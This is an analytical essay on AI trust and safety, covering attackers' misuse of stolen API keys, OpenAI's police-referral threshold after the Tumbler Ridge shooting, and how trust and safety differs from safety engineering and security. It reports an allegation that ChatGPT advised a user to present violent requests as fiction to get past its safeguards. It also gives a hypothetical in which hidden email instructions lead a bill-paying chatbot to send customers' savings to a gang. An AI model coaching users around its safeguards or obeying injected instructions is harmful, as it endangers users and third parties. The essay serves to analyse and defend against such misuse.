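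During some of the break-ins, the attackers also stole the victims' API keys, which let a company's software use Claude at the company's expense. They then used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. This activity would at first have looked to Anthropic like a paying customer's. In a separate case, a politically motivated hacker switched between stolen keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners' normal use.

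Investigators have to distinguish the attacker from the customer before they ban anyone. Anthropic banned the accounts associated with the ShinyHunters affiliates, added measures to detect them if they returned, and contacted the authorities, other companies and victims. It also warns that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because one person with AI can now do work that once required a skilled team.

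Sharing information can make up for some of this. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an influence campaign Anthropic had exposed was linked to an actor OpenAI had banned the year before. The actor had apparently moved to another company's model, and OpenAI made the connection because Anthropic had published enough detail.

### Which cases become public

Companies choose which investigations to publish, and outsiders can't see the rest. Anthropic acknowledges that the cases in its report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. These cases show what some attackers have managed to do, but not how often such attacks happen.

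OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in about two and a half years, and most of them reached few people. Perhaps most such campaigns fail, but the 30 exclude any that escaped detection, so the sample is selected even before anyone decides what to publish. OpenAI also observes that campaigns that place material in real news outlets tend to reach further than those that depend on fake accounts. This is plausible, though partly true by definition, because campaigns are rated higher when they break through to mainstream audiences.

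Companies also have an interest in how the cases make them look. A report about catching foreign spies makes a company seem vigilant, and one about a very capable attacker may make its model seem impressive. Anthropic reports that, apart from one case of illicit copying, none of the misuse it describes involved its most powerful models, Claude Fable and Mythos. That might be because their safeguards work or because misuse of them is harder to detect, and the published cases aren't enough to tell which.

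Still, these incentives don't explain everything, since OpenAI gained little prestige from announcing that users of its product had run a Category 5 campaign. Outsiders can also check parts of the reports, as Fortune did by calling Aaronson, and the official denials in Latin America are public. Attribution is the weakest point, because the evidence linking an account to its operator is usually private conversations and technical data that only the company holds. Independent researchers could say much more about what is typical if they had access to a random sample of closed investigations.

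### What AI gives attackers and defenders

Trust and safety experts outside the AI developers see some misuse that never appears in these reports. Kelley and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, gathered 43 such experts for five workshops between March 2024 and January 2025. Each workshop covered one subject: child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams, or violent extremism. The participants came from 15 countries and from industry, academia, and civil society.

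Participants agreed that AI lets attackers do more, faster. A romance scammer who once wrote to a few people by hand can now supervise chatbots that write to many more. They also worried about people who previously lacked the skill to do harm, such as teenagers who use apps to make fake nude images of classmates. AI also widens the range of victims, since an attacker may need only one photograph of an ordinary person.

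A child safety expert described recognising a victim in a set of AI-generated abuse images. The original abuse had happened years earlier and the victim was now an adult, but someone had used AI to make new images of them. Hash matching works poorly against such images because each new one has a new hash. The expert also said that reports sometimes rose by a couple of hundred per cent in a year while the staff and money to deal with them stagnated.

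The participants hoped AI would help defenders by finding harmful content at scale, assisting with investigations, writing persuasive replies to extremist propaganda, supporting victims, and sparing moderators from looking at the worst material. Kelley and colleagues conclude that AI empowers both attackers and defenders, but their evidence about defenders is weaker. The participants had already seen many of the attacks, while their accounts of defence were more often about the future. One exercise asked them to write an optimistic story about AI reducing harm two years later. The workshops also took place in the offices of Google, which sells AI.

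There is firmer evidence that AI models can help defenders find violations, because Gemini found far more of them on Bluesky than the platform's own system did. But many of its flags were false positives, so a defender using it would still need a second check and people to handle the difficult cases.

Attackers can also stop using the developers' systems. One participant in the workshop on hate and harassment said abusers had started with commercial chatbots and were moving to open-source models as the chatbots' safeguards improved. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer doesn't have to get past a company's classifiers and has no account to ban.

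## When should a user be reported to the police?

When a trust and safety team thinks a user may hurt someone, it can report the user to the police on the company's own initiative, which is called a law enforcement referral. In June 2025 OpenAI considered referring a ChatGPT user in Canada but decided against it, and eight months later she killed eight people. OpenAI has since loosened its rules on referrals, and dozens of plaintiffs are suing it.

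### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then went to her former school, where she killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13, wounded about two dozen other people, and killed herself.

In a letter of 26 February to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, OpenAI's vice president of global policy confirmed the outline of the company's part in this (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had violated the usage policy and whether to tell the police. They found a violation, and OpenAI closed the account, but they did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that the company required for a referral.

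Van Rootselaar then opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning banned users missed. The company found the second account only after her name became public, and gave the information to the police.

Press reports describe a disagreement within OpenAI that O'Leary left out. According to *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, Van Rootselaar had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the conversations. Some thought she might act on what she had described and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers decided not to.

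In April 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

### Who made the decision?

The lawsuits go much further than the press reports, and no court has tested their claims. Families of seven victims sued in April. People who had been at the school filed thirty more complaints on 2 September, and the province sued on 21 September.

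The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team judged the conversations to be a credible threat against real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the September complaints added an accusation that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the investigators. A teacher at the school alleges that the political strategist Chris Lehane, who heads the global affairs team, or someone under him made the decision, and that Altman ratified it. She makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning she believes it but doesn't know it first-hand. In an amended complaint filed on 8 December, the husband of the murdered educational assistant alleges that OpenAI rejected the recommendation twice.

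Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision or that investigators reported to Lehane. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public relations considerations played no part. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* reports that OpenAI has also told the court that Altman was not involved, and that the company was not trying to protect its image, valuation or an IPO.

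Kwon's denial concerns who decided and why, so it doesn't contradict the claim that some staff wanted to call the police. The Wall Street Journal reported that claim months before the September complaints, and it has fairly good support. The claim about Lehane has much less. British Columbia's complaint also blames OpenAI's leaders, but Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, so it isn't independent confirmation. If Kwon is right about who reports to whom, the decision probably came from Kwon's own part of the company.

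### Credible and imminent

A company spokeswoman described the threshold in force in June 2025 as a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". A threat can be credible without being imminent. The investigators may have believed that Van Rootselaar was capable of shooting people but seen no sign that she would do it soon.

If that was their view, they were right about the timing, because the attack was eight months away. Even a reviewer who had known its date could have concluded in June that it wasn't imminent. The problem may therefore have been the rule more than anyone's reading of the conversations. Requiring imminence makes sense for an emergency call, when officers have to leave at once, but it works poorly for danger that develops more slowly.

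O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and policing, some of whom now help to assess difficult cases. It had also made its criteria "more flexible", because someone planning violence may not tell ChatGPT the target, means and timing. Facebook's old test for threats had a similar weakness, since it required three of four such details. O'Leary wrote that under the revised rules, OpenAI would refer the account to the police if it were discovered today.

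Two weeks after the shooting, the company could hardly have said anything else, and outsiders can't check the claim because the detailed criteria are private. O'Leary wrote that the work with experts had begun "several months" earlier, so at least some of the changes came before the attack. She did not mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had already banned under the old criteria. Reviewing those banned for violence might have brought this account back to someone's attention in time.

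OpenAI also promised Canada a direct contact for the police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on how sensitive its automatic systems are. In a public statement that April, it still said it notifies the police of an "imminent and credible" risk. The revision seems to have changed how much evidence of imminence staff need without removing the requirement.

### How sure should a company be?

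The argument for a lower threshold is that a missed attack is far worse than a wasted police visit. A simple calculation shows how far this argument goes. Let *p* be the probability that a user is going to attack someone, *s* the chance that a referral would stop the attack, *L* the harm the attack would do, and *C* the harm of reporting a harmless person. Then a referral does more good than harm when:

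p × s × L > (1 − p) × C

Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken referral, and the police would stop one attack in five. The company should then report anyone whose probability of attacking is above about 0.5%, even though more than 99% of the people just above that threshold are harmless. At the threshold, the police would make about 1,000 visits to harmless people for every attack they prevented.

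These numbers are invented, and people who favour a high threshold could dispute all of them. A mistaken referral may do more harm than an awkward conversation with police at the door. Armed officers might arrive while someone is in a mental health crisis, or a teenager might get a police record for writing a horror story. In some countries the police treat anger at the government as a crime. The chance of stopping an attack would also fall as referrals increased, because police who receive thousands of them can't investigate each one properly.

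It is also hard to estimate how likely a particular user is to commit violence. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) points out that people talk about violence in fictional, historical, political and personal ways as well as dangerous ones. Mistaking a novelist or historian for a dangerous user is worse when it leads to a police report than when it leads to a ban, because a police visit can't be reversed on appeal as a ban can.

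A lower threshold would also affect people who are never reported. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts might confide in a chatbot, which could encourage them to get help. If they expected the conversation to reach the police, they might tell no one. This is one of the traditional reasons for keeping therapy confidential. OpenAI says that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to seek professional help more than 500 times. The advice evidently wasn't enough in her case, but we can't infer from that how often it works for others.

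OpenAI gives users' privacy as its main reason for caution, and the concern is genuine because people tell its product so much. But the company has also used privacy in ways that protect itself. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to give the province Van Rootselaar's chat history. OpenAI later asked the court to keep the conversations sealed, citing the police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of electronic messages.

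On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found none of these reasons sufficient. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that neither the RCMP nor any other authority in the province had asked for secrecy, and that the province opposed it. Corley allowed OpenAI to black out only specific guidance on making weapons and references to third parties. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. If it doesn't, the company has more freedom to contact the police than its argument implied.

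### A therapist's duty

In September, Proctor (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* that OpenAI had first responded to the lawsuits by arguing that they belonged in British Columbia. The company has also argued that the law did not require it to warn anyone.

American law rarely holds people responsible for failing to protect a stranger from someone else. Therapists are an exception because of the Tarasoff case, in which a patient told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

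OpenAI denies that it has a therapist's "special duty to warn", and there are good reasons to treat the two differently. A therapist knows the patient's name, is trained to assess them and sees them in person, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users. A therapist's duty also generally applies only when they could identify the victim. OpenAI told the court that more than 10,000 of Van Rootselaar's messages mentioned neither the school nor any of the plaintiffs. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company has made a similar argument in a case over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned.

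The plaintiffs reply that ChatGPT took part in the planning. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told reporters that this was different from someone typing "Where can I buy a gun?" into Google (Claims Journal, 2026). The amended complaint alleges that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to present violent requests as fiction to get past its safeguards, and that her last conversation, on the day of the attack, was titled "School Shooting Timing".

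OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively and says that ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 of her requests. Both sides could be right, since a chatbot can refuse many requests and still give dangerous answers to others. The figure is evidence that the safeguards often worked, but it is also awkward for the defence because a company might be expected to notice a user who triggers 1,800 refusals, especially if many of them came after the ban.

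A duty to warn that applied only when staff had read a worrying conversation could also encourage companies to read fewer conversations, since that would reduce their legal risk. A law could prevent this by requiring companies to look for threats, but that would put everyone's conversations under compulsory surveillance.

Tarasoff also shows that telling the police doesn't guarantee safety. The plaintiffs argue that a referral could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but that depends on what the RCMP would have found in June 2025 and what it could lawfully have done about it.

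### The case for outside rules

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, argues that companies should not set these rules themselves. Marple now co-directs Maiden Labs, a non-profit that works to identify AI risks, and favours requiring AI companies to report violent threats. Marple told Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are "the same people who make money from it".

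Marple's experience of the team dates from 2024, so Marple did not witness the decision. The argument doesn't depend on Marple's account, though. Even if Kwon is right that public relations played no part, OpenAI chose its own threshold, applied it in private, and later decided it had been too high, and outsiders learned about this only because of a massacre and a leak.

Compulsory reporting has a precedent in American law, which requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material when they find it. But an abuse image is itself evidence of a crime, whereas a report about Van Rootselaar in June 2025 would have been a prediction. If the law punished companies only for failing to report, they would have a strong incentive to report anything that sounded violent and leave the police to assess it.

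Marple's point about independent authority is therefore stronger than the case for reporting every threat. A regulator could approve the threshold for reporting, inspect a sample of cases that fell just below it, and require companies to publish the results, without making them report every violent conversation.

### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter, or about two a day. The police seem to contact the company in emergencies less often than it contacts them. On its transparency page, OpenAI reports 28 emergency government requests for user data in the whole first half of 2026.

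Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that OpenAI gave no baseline for the figure. Without a figure from an earlier quarter, nobody outside the company can tell whether the looser criteria led to more referrals. It would also help to know how many accounts the reviewers considered. Referring 200 out of 250 would mean they reported nearly everyone who worried them, while referring 200 out of 20,000 would mean they were still very selective.

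Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that the company gave no breakdown by place or outcome. A police visit carries different risks in different countries, and outcomes would give some idea of how many referrals concerned a real danger. OpenAI linked to two news stories as examples of referrals that had made a difference, but two successes don't show how often its referrals are right.

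Outcomes are hard to interpret even when they are known. If officers visit someone who then hurts nobody, they may have prevented an attack or frightened a harmless person. What they found during the visit, such as a weapon or a written plan, would be better evidence. Statistics about referrals alone would also leave out cases like Van Rootselaar's, because OpenAI never referred her. To find such cases, the company would have to follow up some of the people it decided not to report.

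OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. It has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data", but hasn't said which data.

### After the ban

Banning a user is the standard penalty in trust and safety, and it works well when the harm happens on the platform, as with spam. But Van Rootselaar could shoot people without ChatGPT, so closing her account did not remove the danger. It also meant that OpenAI could no longer see new messages from her on that account.

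Staff needed evidence that an attack was imminent before they could call the police, but banning Van Rootselaar ended the conversations in which such evidence was most likely to appear. When she came back with a second account, OpenAI didn't recognise her, so nobody reviewed her new messages alongside her old ones. Leaving the first account open and monitoring it would have let OpenAI keep track of her, but the company would then have been knowingly providing a service to a possible killer and secretly monitoring someone it didn't consider dangerous enough to report.

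OpenAI's newer measures offer some alternatives to reporting a user to the police. In October, it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation when someone fixates on violence, and that the company might temporarily pause the account if this kept happening. A pause at least gives the user a reason to return to the same account, where reviewers can see what came before. Since July, OpenAI has also told parents when it deactivates a teenager's account for violence, if their accounts are linked. This brings in someone who knows the user and can talk to them. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other new limits, on information about past mass attacks, apply to users of any age.

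Stricter answers can drive a user away too. According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), OpenAI told the court that after a series of cautious replies, Van Rootselaar complained about the new version of ChatGPT and said she would use a different AI. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. OpenAI reasonably offers this as evidence that its updates did not make violent material easier to get. But if she did switch, the other company would have known nothing about her history.

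She had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox. AI developers share information about propaganda networks, but sharing a private person's violent conversations with other companies would be much harder to justify. The police can lawfully collect such evidence from several companies, which is a good reason to consider a referral whenever a company bans someone for apparently planning violence, even if no attack seems imminent. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many accounts it bans for violence, so we can't tell whether the police would receive a few hundred more cases a year under such a rule or many thousands.

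## How does trust and safety differ from safety engineering and information security?

When a company decides whether to report a user to the police, it has to judge what that person might do. It usually isn't dealing with a malfunction or a break-in, but people who write about AI risk tend to divide the subject between safety engineering and information security.

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two fields. Safety work tries to stop a system from harming the world around it, and has mostly dealt with accidents. Security work protects the system itself from malicious outsiders. The paper argues that AI companies should plan explicitly for both, because people trained in one field can overlook the other. For example, American medical device manufacturers already had to manage safety risks, but in 2014 the Food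 and Drug Administration had to issue separate guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity.

The two definitions combine two questions: what needs protecting, and whether anyone is trying to do harm. In an accident, a system hurts people without anyone intending it, while in a break-in, someone deliberately attacks the system. A scammer who has a chatbot write fake invoices intends to hurt people but leaves the system intact. Qi and colleagues accept that safety work increasingly has to deal with malicious people, but they mostly discuss attacks on the system that go on to cause harm, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The scammer may not need a jailbreak, because a fake invoice looks like ordinary office work.

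Later writers also omit trust and safety. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) recommends teams of developers, safety engineers, cybersecurity experts, ethicists, lawyers and social scientists, but not trust and safety staff. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, draws on a review of 383 AI safety papers and places the field in the same tradition as aviation, nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity, without mentioning trust and safety.

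| | Safety engineering | Information security | Trust and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as failure | The system causes harm, even if every part works | An attacker reads, changes or blocks something without permission | Someone uses a working product to hurt people |
| Who or what causes it | Poor design, management or information | An attacker who adapts | Abusers, and features that help them |
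| How staff measure risk | Likelihood and severity of accidents, or strength of controls | What a capable attacker could do | Prevalence and severity of each harm |
| How much harm they tolerate | Ideally none | Ideally no way around a defence | Some, because stopping it all would block harmless users |
| Usual remedy | Redesign the system | Close the hole | Act against the abuser, or change a rule or feature |
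| What they keep secret | Relatively little | Weaknesses that attackers could exploit | Detection methods and detailed guidance |
| How they regard users | People who make understandable mistakes | People whose identity and input need checking | Customers, victims and abusers |

### What counts as failure

Engineers traditionally explained an accident as a chain of broken parts and human errors, and tried to prevent each failure. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that this method misses many modern accidents. She treats accidents as failures of control. A system has to stay within certain limits, such as a maximum pressure, and an accident happens when nothing keeps it there. Software can cause an accident while doing exactly what its developers intended, if they misunderstood what the system needed.

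Leveson's main example is a 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warmed it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the catalyst pellets inside. Tests had once proved this, but the composition of the pellets had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The reaction produced gas. An automatic system then closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the exhaust, but this also trapped the gas, and the reactor exploded. The protective equipment worked as its designers had intended. The operators had added heat when the reactor was already too hot, but they had no training in starting the plant and their instruments didn't show how fast the temperature was rising.

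Information security specialists plan for an opponent, often starting with a threat model that describes what needs protecting, who might attack it and how. They generally want to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. In a chatbot, this means strangers can't read users' conversations, nobody can tamper with how the model works, and the service stays online. A breach is a failure even if it has not yet hurt anyone. For instance, critics of research on jailbreaks say the bomb-making instructions people extract from models are too naive to be dangerous. Qi and colleagues reply that a broken safeguard is still a security failure, and that it will matter more as models become more capable.

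Alex Stamos, who trained in information security, found as Facebook's chief security officer that most of the bad things that happened to users had nothing to do with hacking. *Fighting the Forever War*, a draft textbook by Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn, defines abuse as "the technically correct use of the products we build to cause harm". Before the 2016 American election, Russian trolls used fake Facebook accounts to pose as Americans and organise groups around political disputes. Hackers also took part in the wider propaganda campaign, but the trolls did not have to hack Facebook because they used its accounts and groups as designed.

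The phrase "technically correct" is harder to apply to AI. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot is using it correctly, by typing text into a text box, but is also attacking it, by defeating a safeguard. They might then use the answer to harass someone. A security team and a trust and safety team could each reasonably claim responsibility for the case.

### Measuring and tolerating risk

Engineers can use past accidents to help estimate how often a fault will occur. Qi and colleagues explain that this works badly for attacks because a fault that happens by accident once in a million times may happen every time for an attacker who knows how to trigger it. Security specialists therefore prepare for the worst case. Leveson also distrusts probabilities, for a different reason, and defines risk by how well a system's controls can keep it within its limits.

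Trust and safety teams count harms that are already happening. According to Stamos and colleagues, Facebook once used a grid that compared how badly each kind of abuse hurt its victims with how responsible the product was for it. Terrorism might happen without Facebook, whereas sextortion depended almost entirely on products like it. Managers used the grid, along with the prevalence of each abuse, to help decide where to put staff. This is a sensible way to divide a limited budget, but it works poorly for an abuse that nobody has seen yet, because the measured prevalence of that abuse is zero.

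The professions also have different ideals. Leveson (2019) defines safety as the absence of losses. Qi and colleagues say that security researchers often lose faith in a defence after a single attack gets past it. Trust and safety staff, however, expect some abuse to continue. Brookings' *Dual-use regulation* calls terrorism and hate "an inevitable bug" of digital communications. A messaging service could stop most scams by preventing strangers from contacting each other, but that would also stop people from answering advertisements or finding lost relatives.

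Security practice falls far short of its ideal, though. Stamos estimates, from experience rather than measurement, that passwords and account handling cause by far the most harm in information security, while specialists prefer to talk about rare and ingenious attacks. If the estimate is right, companies have tolerated a well-known weakness for decades because replacing passwords is expensive and inconvenient, which is much like how a trust and safety team reasons.

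Safety and security work differ in how much they need to keep secret. When the United States considered helping other countries with nuclear technology, it was often easier to share safety techniques than security techniques, because security techniques could reveal weaknesses at American sites. A trust and safety team needs both openness and secrecy. It has to publish its rules so that people can follow them, but it also has to keep some details of enforcement secret, because a spammer who knew that the company flags accounts after 100 messages an hour would stay just under that limit.

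### One fraud, three investigations

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that can read customers' email and pay their bills from a linked bank account. In one month, 60 customers, most of them over 75, lose a total of $400,000. A gang phoned 51 of them, said that criminals were emptying their accounts, and told them to have the chatbot move their savings to a "safe account". Each of these customers confirmed the payment when the chatbot asked. The gang sent the other nine emails with hidden instructions, and the chatbot made the payments after reading them. The gang also uses its own accounts with the company to write scripts for the calls.

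The security team would start with the nine emails that contain a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in material a model will read. The team would trace how text in an email could trigger a payment, then change the software so that only the customer can authorise one. It would also check whether the emails had exposed private data, tell the affected customers, and keep the exact wording of the injection secret until the repair was finished. But it might close the other 51 cases without finding anything wrong, because those customers had logged in with their own passwords and asked for the payments themselves.

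A safety engineer could use Leveson's four-step method on all 60. The engineer first names the loss and the dangerous condition that leads to it, here a payment that the customer would not want if they knew who was receiving it. The second step is to diagram who controls what, from the company's managers to the chatbot and the bank, and what information each receives. Third, the engineer looks for unsafe actions, such as sending someone's savings to a new recipient immediately. The last step is to work out how each action could happen. Here, the software treated a customer's "yes" as proof that the customer understood the payment, and it could not detect that dozens of other customers had just paid the same recipient.

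The engineer would probably recommend holding large payments to new recipients for a day and checking recipients across all accounts. The engineer's report would also examine why managers released the product without these controls, and other companies with similar products could learn from it. But the gang would still be free, and it might ask for smaller payments or tell its victims to wait a day. Leveson's method covers deliberate harm as well as accidents, so the engineer could analyse these tactics too, once somebody had noticed them.

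Trust and safety teams are responsible for noticing them. Stamos and colleagues describe a similar investigation at SnickSnack, an invented social network. A manager sees that a dozen apparently unrelated accounts are posting oddly similar videos of children. An investigator finds that the accounts came from one phone, and that their owner is offering the children for sex. The investigator waits until the company's lawyer has reported the case to the American clearinghouse and the FBI, then disables the accounts in a way that preserves the evidence. Staff later change their guidelines and how they detect fake accounts.

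Investigators in the fraud case might likewise begin with a complaint from a victim's daughter, follow the payments to the gang's bank accounts, and find the customers who were writing phone scripts. They would ban the gang's accounts, inform the police and the banks, and warn customers who had received a call but not yet paid. They could easily miss the fault in the software, though, because the nine email cases involve the same gang and recipients as the others. If they missed it, another gang could use the same trick.

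They could also harm the people they meant to protect. The phrase "safe account" would appear mostly in the victims' conversations, because the victims were repeating what the gang had told them. If the company suspended everyone a fraud classifier flagged, it would lock out frightened pensioners.

The three teams would also describe the size of the problem differently. Safety engineers would look at the rate of fraud. If the chatbot makes 10 million payments a month, 60 frauds is 6 per million, which sounds tiny. The rate would hardly matter to the security team, because the gang could send its email to every customer tomorrow. The trust and safety team would look at the average loss, about $6,700, and at how many victims could afford it.

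### Tests that would be crimes

A security tester can break into a company's computers with its permission and leave without damaging anything. Testing an image generator for child sexual abuse images is different because a successful test produces an illegal image. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports that American federal law gave such testers no protection. Arkansas had an exception for testing, but a state cannot exempt anyone from federal law.

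Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who contributed to the textbook with Stamos, told Mithani that red-teamers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while abusers face no such limit. Security researchers once had a similar problem, but in 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. Pfefferkorn suggests a similar public promise for child safety testing, but would prefer an act of Congress because a later government could withdraw a promise.

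Testers can check separately whether a model can depict each element of an illegal image. Thorn, a non-profit that builds child protection technology, suggests that a model that can depict both children and naked adults can probably combine the two. Filtering one of these elements out of the training data may not prevent this. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani that her team had filtered out about 94% of a model's training data for a concept such as children, and could still get a picture of a child wearing glasses. The experiment is good evidence that filtering can fail, but because it used glasses as a legal stand-in for illegal content, it can't establish how often a particular model would produce abuse images.

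Thorn also relies on outside partners that can legally store and review real abuse images. If one of its detection models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for the partners' feedback, whereas an ordinary security team could reproduce a fault and try a fix the same day.

The main objection to a legal exception is that abusers might pose as testers. In response, Pfefferkorn proposes covering only a company's employees and contractors. This would make impersonation harder but exclude independent researchers, who already have less protection than their counterparts in security. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* notes that AI companies' policies don't allow outsiders to jailbreak their chatbots even to look for threats to national security. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise of protection for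 people who test in good faith.

Britain has gone further than the United States. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies*, about the Crime and Policing Bill, Hanson (2025) explained that developers could not tell when their safeguards had failed or whether a repair had worked. The government therefore proposed a defence for authorised testers that covers child abuse images, advice on grooming children, extreme pornography, and intimate images shared without consent. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records a promise of "rigorous conditions" for the testers.

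The bill became law on 29 April 2026, but it does not by itself permit any testing. According to the government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), a minister has to authorise testers through regulations, which Parliament must approve. In July the law firm DWF reported in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that only some of the act's provisions had come into force. A developer that wants to test a model therefore needs its own authorisation.

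Legal risk may extend beyond testers. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) warn that providing a model can expose developers, researchers and company representatives to legal risk when users generate abuse images. Goger works at Bavaria's central office for prosecuting cybercrime. A developer could therefore face legal risk both for testing its model and for releasing it without enough testing.

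### A third professional culture?

These differences suggest that trust and safety is a professional culture distinct from safety engineering and information security. That description is useful only if trust and safety can't be described more simply as a branch of security, a form of customer service, or a way of complying with the law.

Trust and safety could reasonably be considered part of information security. Stamos's security team at Facebook, for example, uncovered the Russian accounts. Trust and safety staff, like security staff, face opponents who change tactics, which is why Stamos calls the work "a naturally adversarial process" in TWiT's *This Week in Google 692 Transcript*. Threat intelligence investigators could move to a security department and do much the same job.

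But the security community had traditionally neglected abuse such as harassment and exploitation, Stamos said in MIT Technology Review's *Facebook Security Chief*. Knowing how to secure a database doesn't help someone judge whether a joke about a politician is a threat. Stamos has some reason to stress trust and safety's independence, since he teaches it and wants universities to teach it as a discipline, but the two fields do require different expertise.

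History better supports the claim that trust and safety is customer service. In *From Community Governance to Customer Service and Back Again*, Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci (2023) describe Tripod, an early website that hosted people's homepages. Zuckerman, a co-founder, wrote its terms of service in 1995, and its "abuse" team was part of the customer service department. When users uploaded child abuse images, an employee periodically drove them on floppy disks to the nearest FBI field office, 150 miles away, because the FBI did not want them by email. OpenAI still places its trust and safety operations within customer support.

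Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci use "customer service" mainly to describe who holds power. In their model, a company's professionals make the rules and users have little say. They contrast this with communities such as LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world whose users had approved 44 petitions for changes by 1996, including one for a procedure to settle disputes. The customer service model is compatible with a separate trust and safety profession, and they describe it as the result of professionalisation.

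The everyday aims of the two jobs also conflict. Charlotte Willner, who ran trust and safety operations at Pinterest, told Stamos's class that teams which grow out of customer support often inherit the wrong measures, such as how quickly they answer messages. An agent who promptly restores a scammer's account serves that customer well but endangers potential victims, many of whom aren't customers.

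Trust and safety teams do some of their work to comply with the law, including reporting child abuse images and completing the paperwork that European law requires. That share may grow if Citron and Waldman are right that companies are turning trust and safety into a compliance department. But Stamos and colleagues say companies have so far made most trust and safety decisions voluntarily.

A paying customer might have a chatbot write vicious but lawful insults about a neighbour's child. The security team finds no intrusion, customer support has a satisfied customer, and the lawyers see no legal duty to act. Someone still has to decide whether the company should allow it. That decision isn't security, customer support or legal work, so trust and safety is a distinct job. It is less clear whether the people who do it share a distinct culture. They have no common training, and the investigators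 among them have more in common with security staff than with the people who write rules about insults.

### When the chatbot writes the content

On a social network, one user's post may harm another user, and the company can punish the poster to protect the other user. A chatbot writes its own answers, so the person harmed may be the only person in the conversation.

Tech Policy Press' *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* describes a workshop in which a participant told a chatbot about mental health problems and received a list of the tallest bridges in New York. When someone asked for a meal plan of under 1,000 calories, a model also gave them a detailed one, which could encourage an eating disorder. Neither person abused the product, so banning them would have been pointless and cruel.

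Qi and colleagues would call these safety problems, because the system harms someone without an attacker. The remedy is also closer to Leveson's. A list of bridges is harmless to a tourist, and the software that produced it may have worked as its developers intended. The developers have to change how the model uses what the person said earlier, as an engineer at Moerdijk would have had to change what the operators could see. Trust and safety staff can help by explaining how people talk about suicide or hide an eating disorder, but they cannot solve the problem through enforcement.

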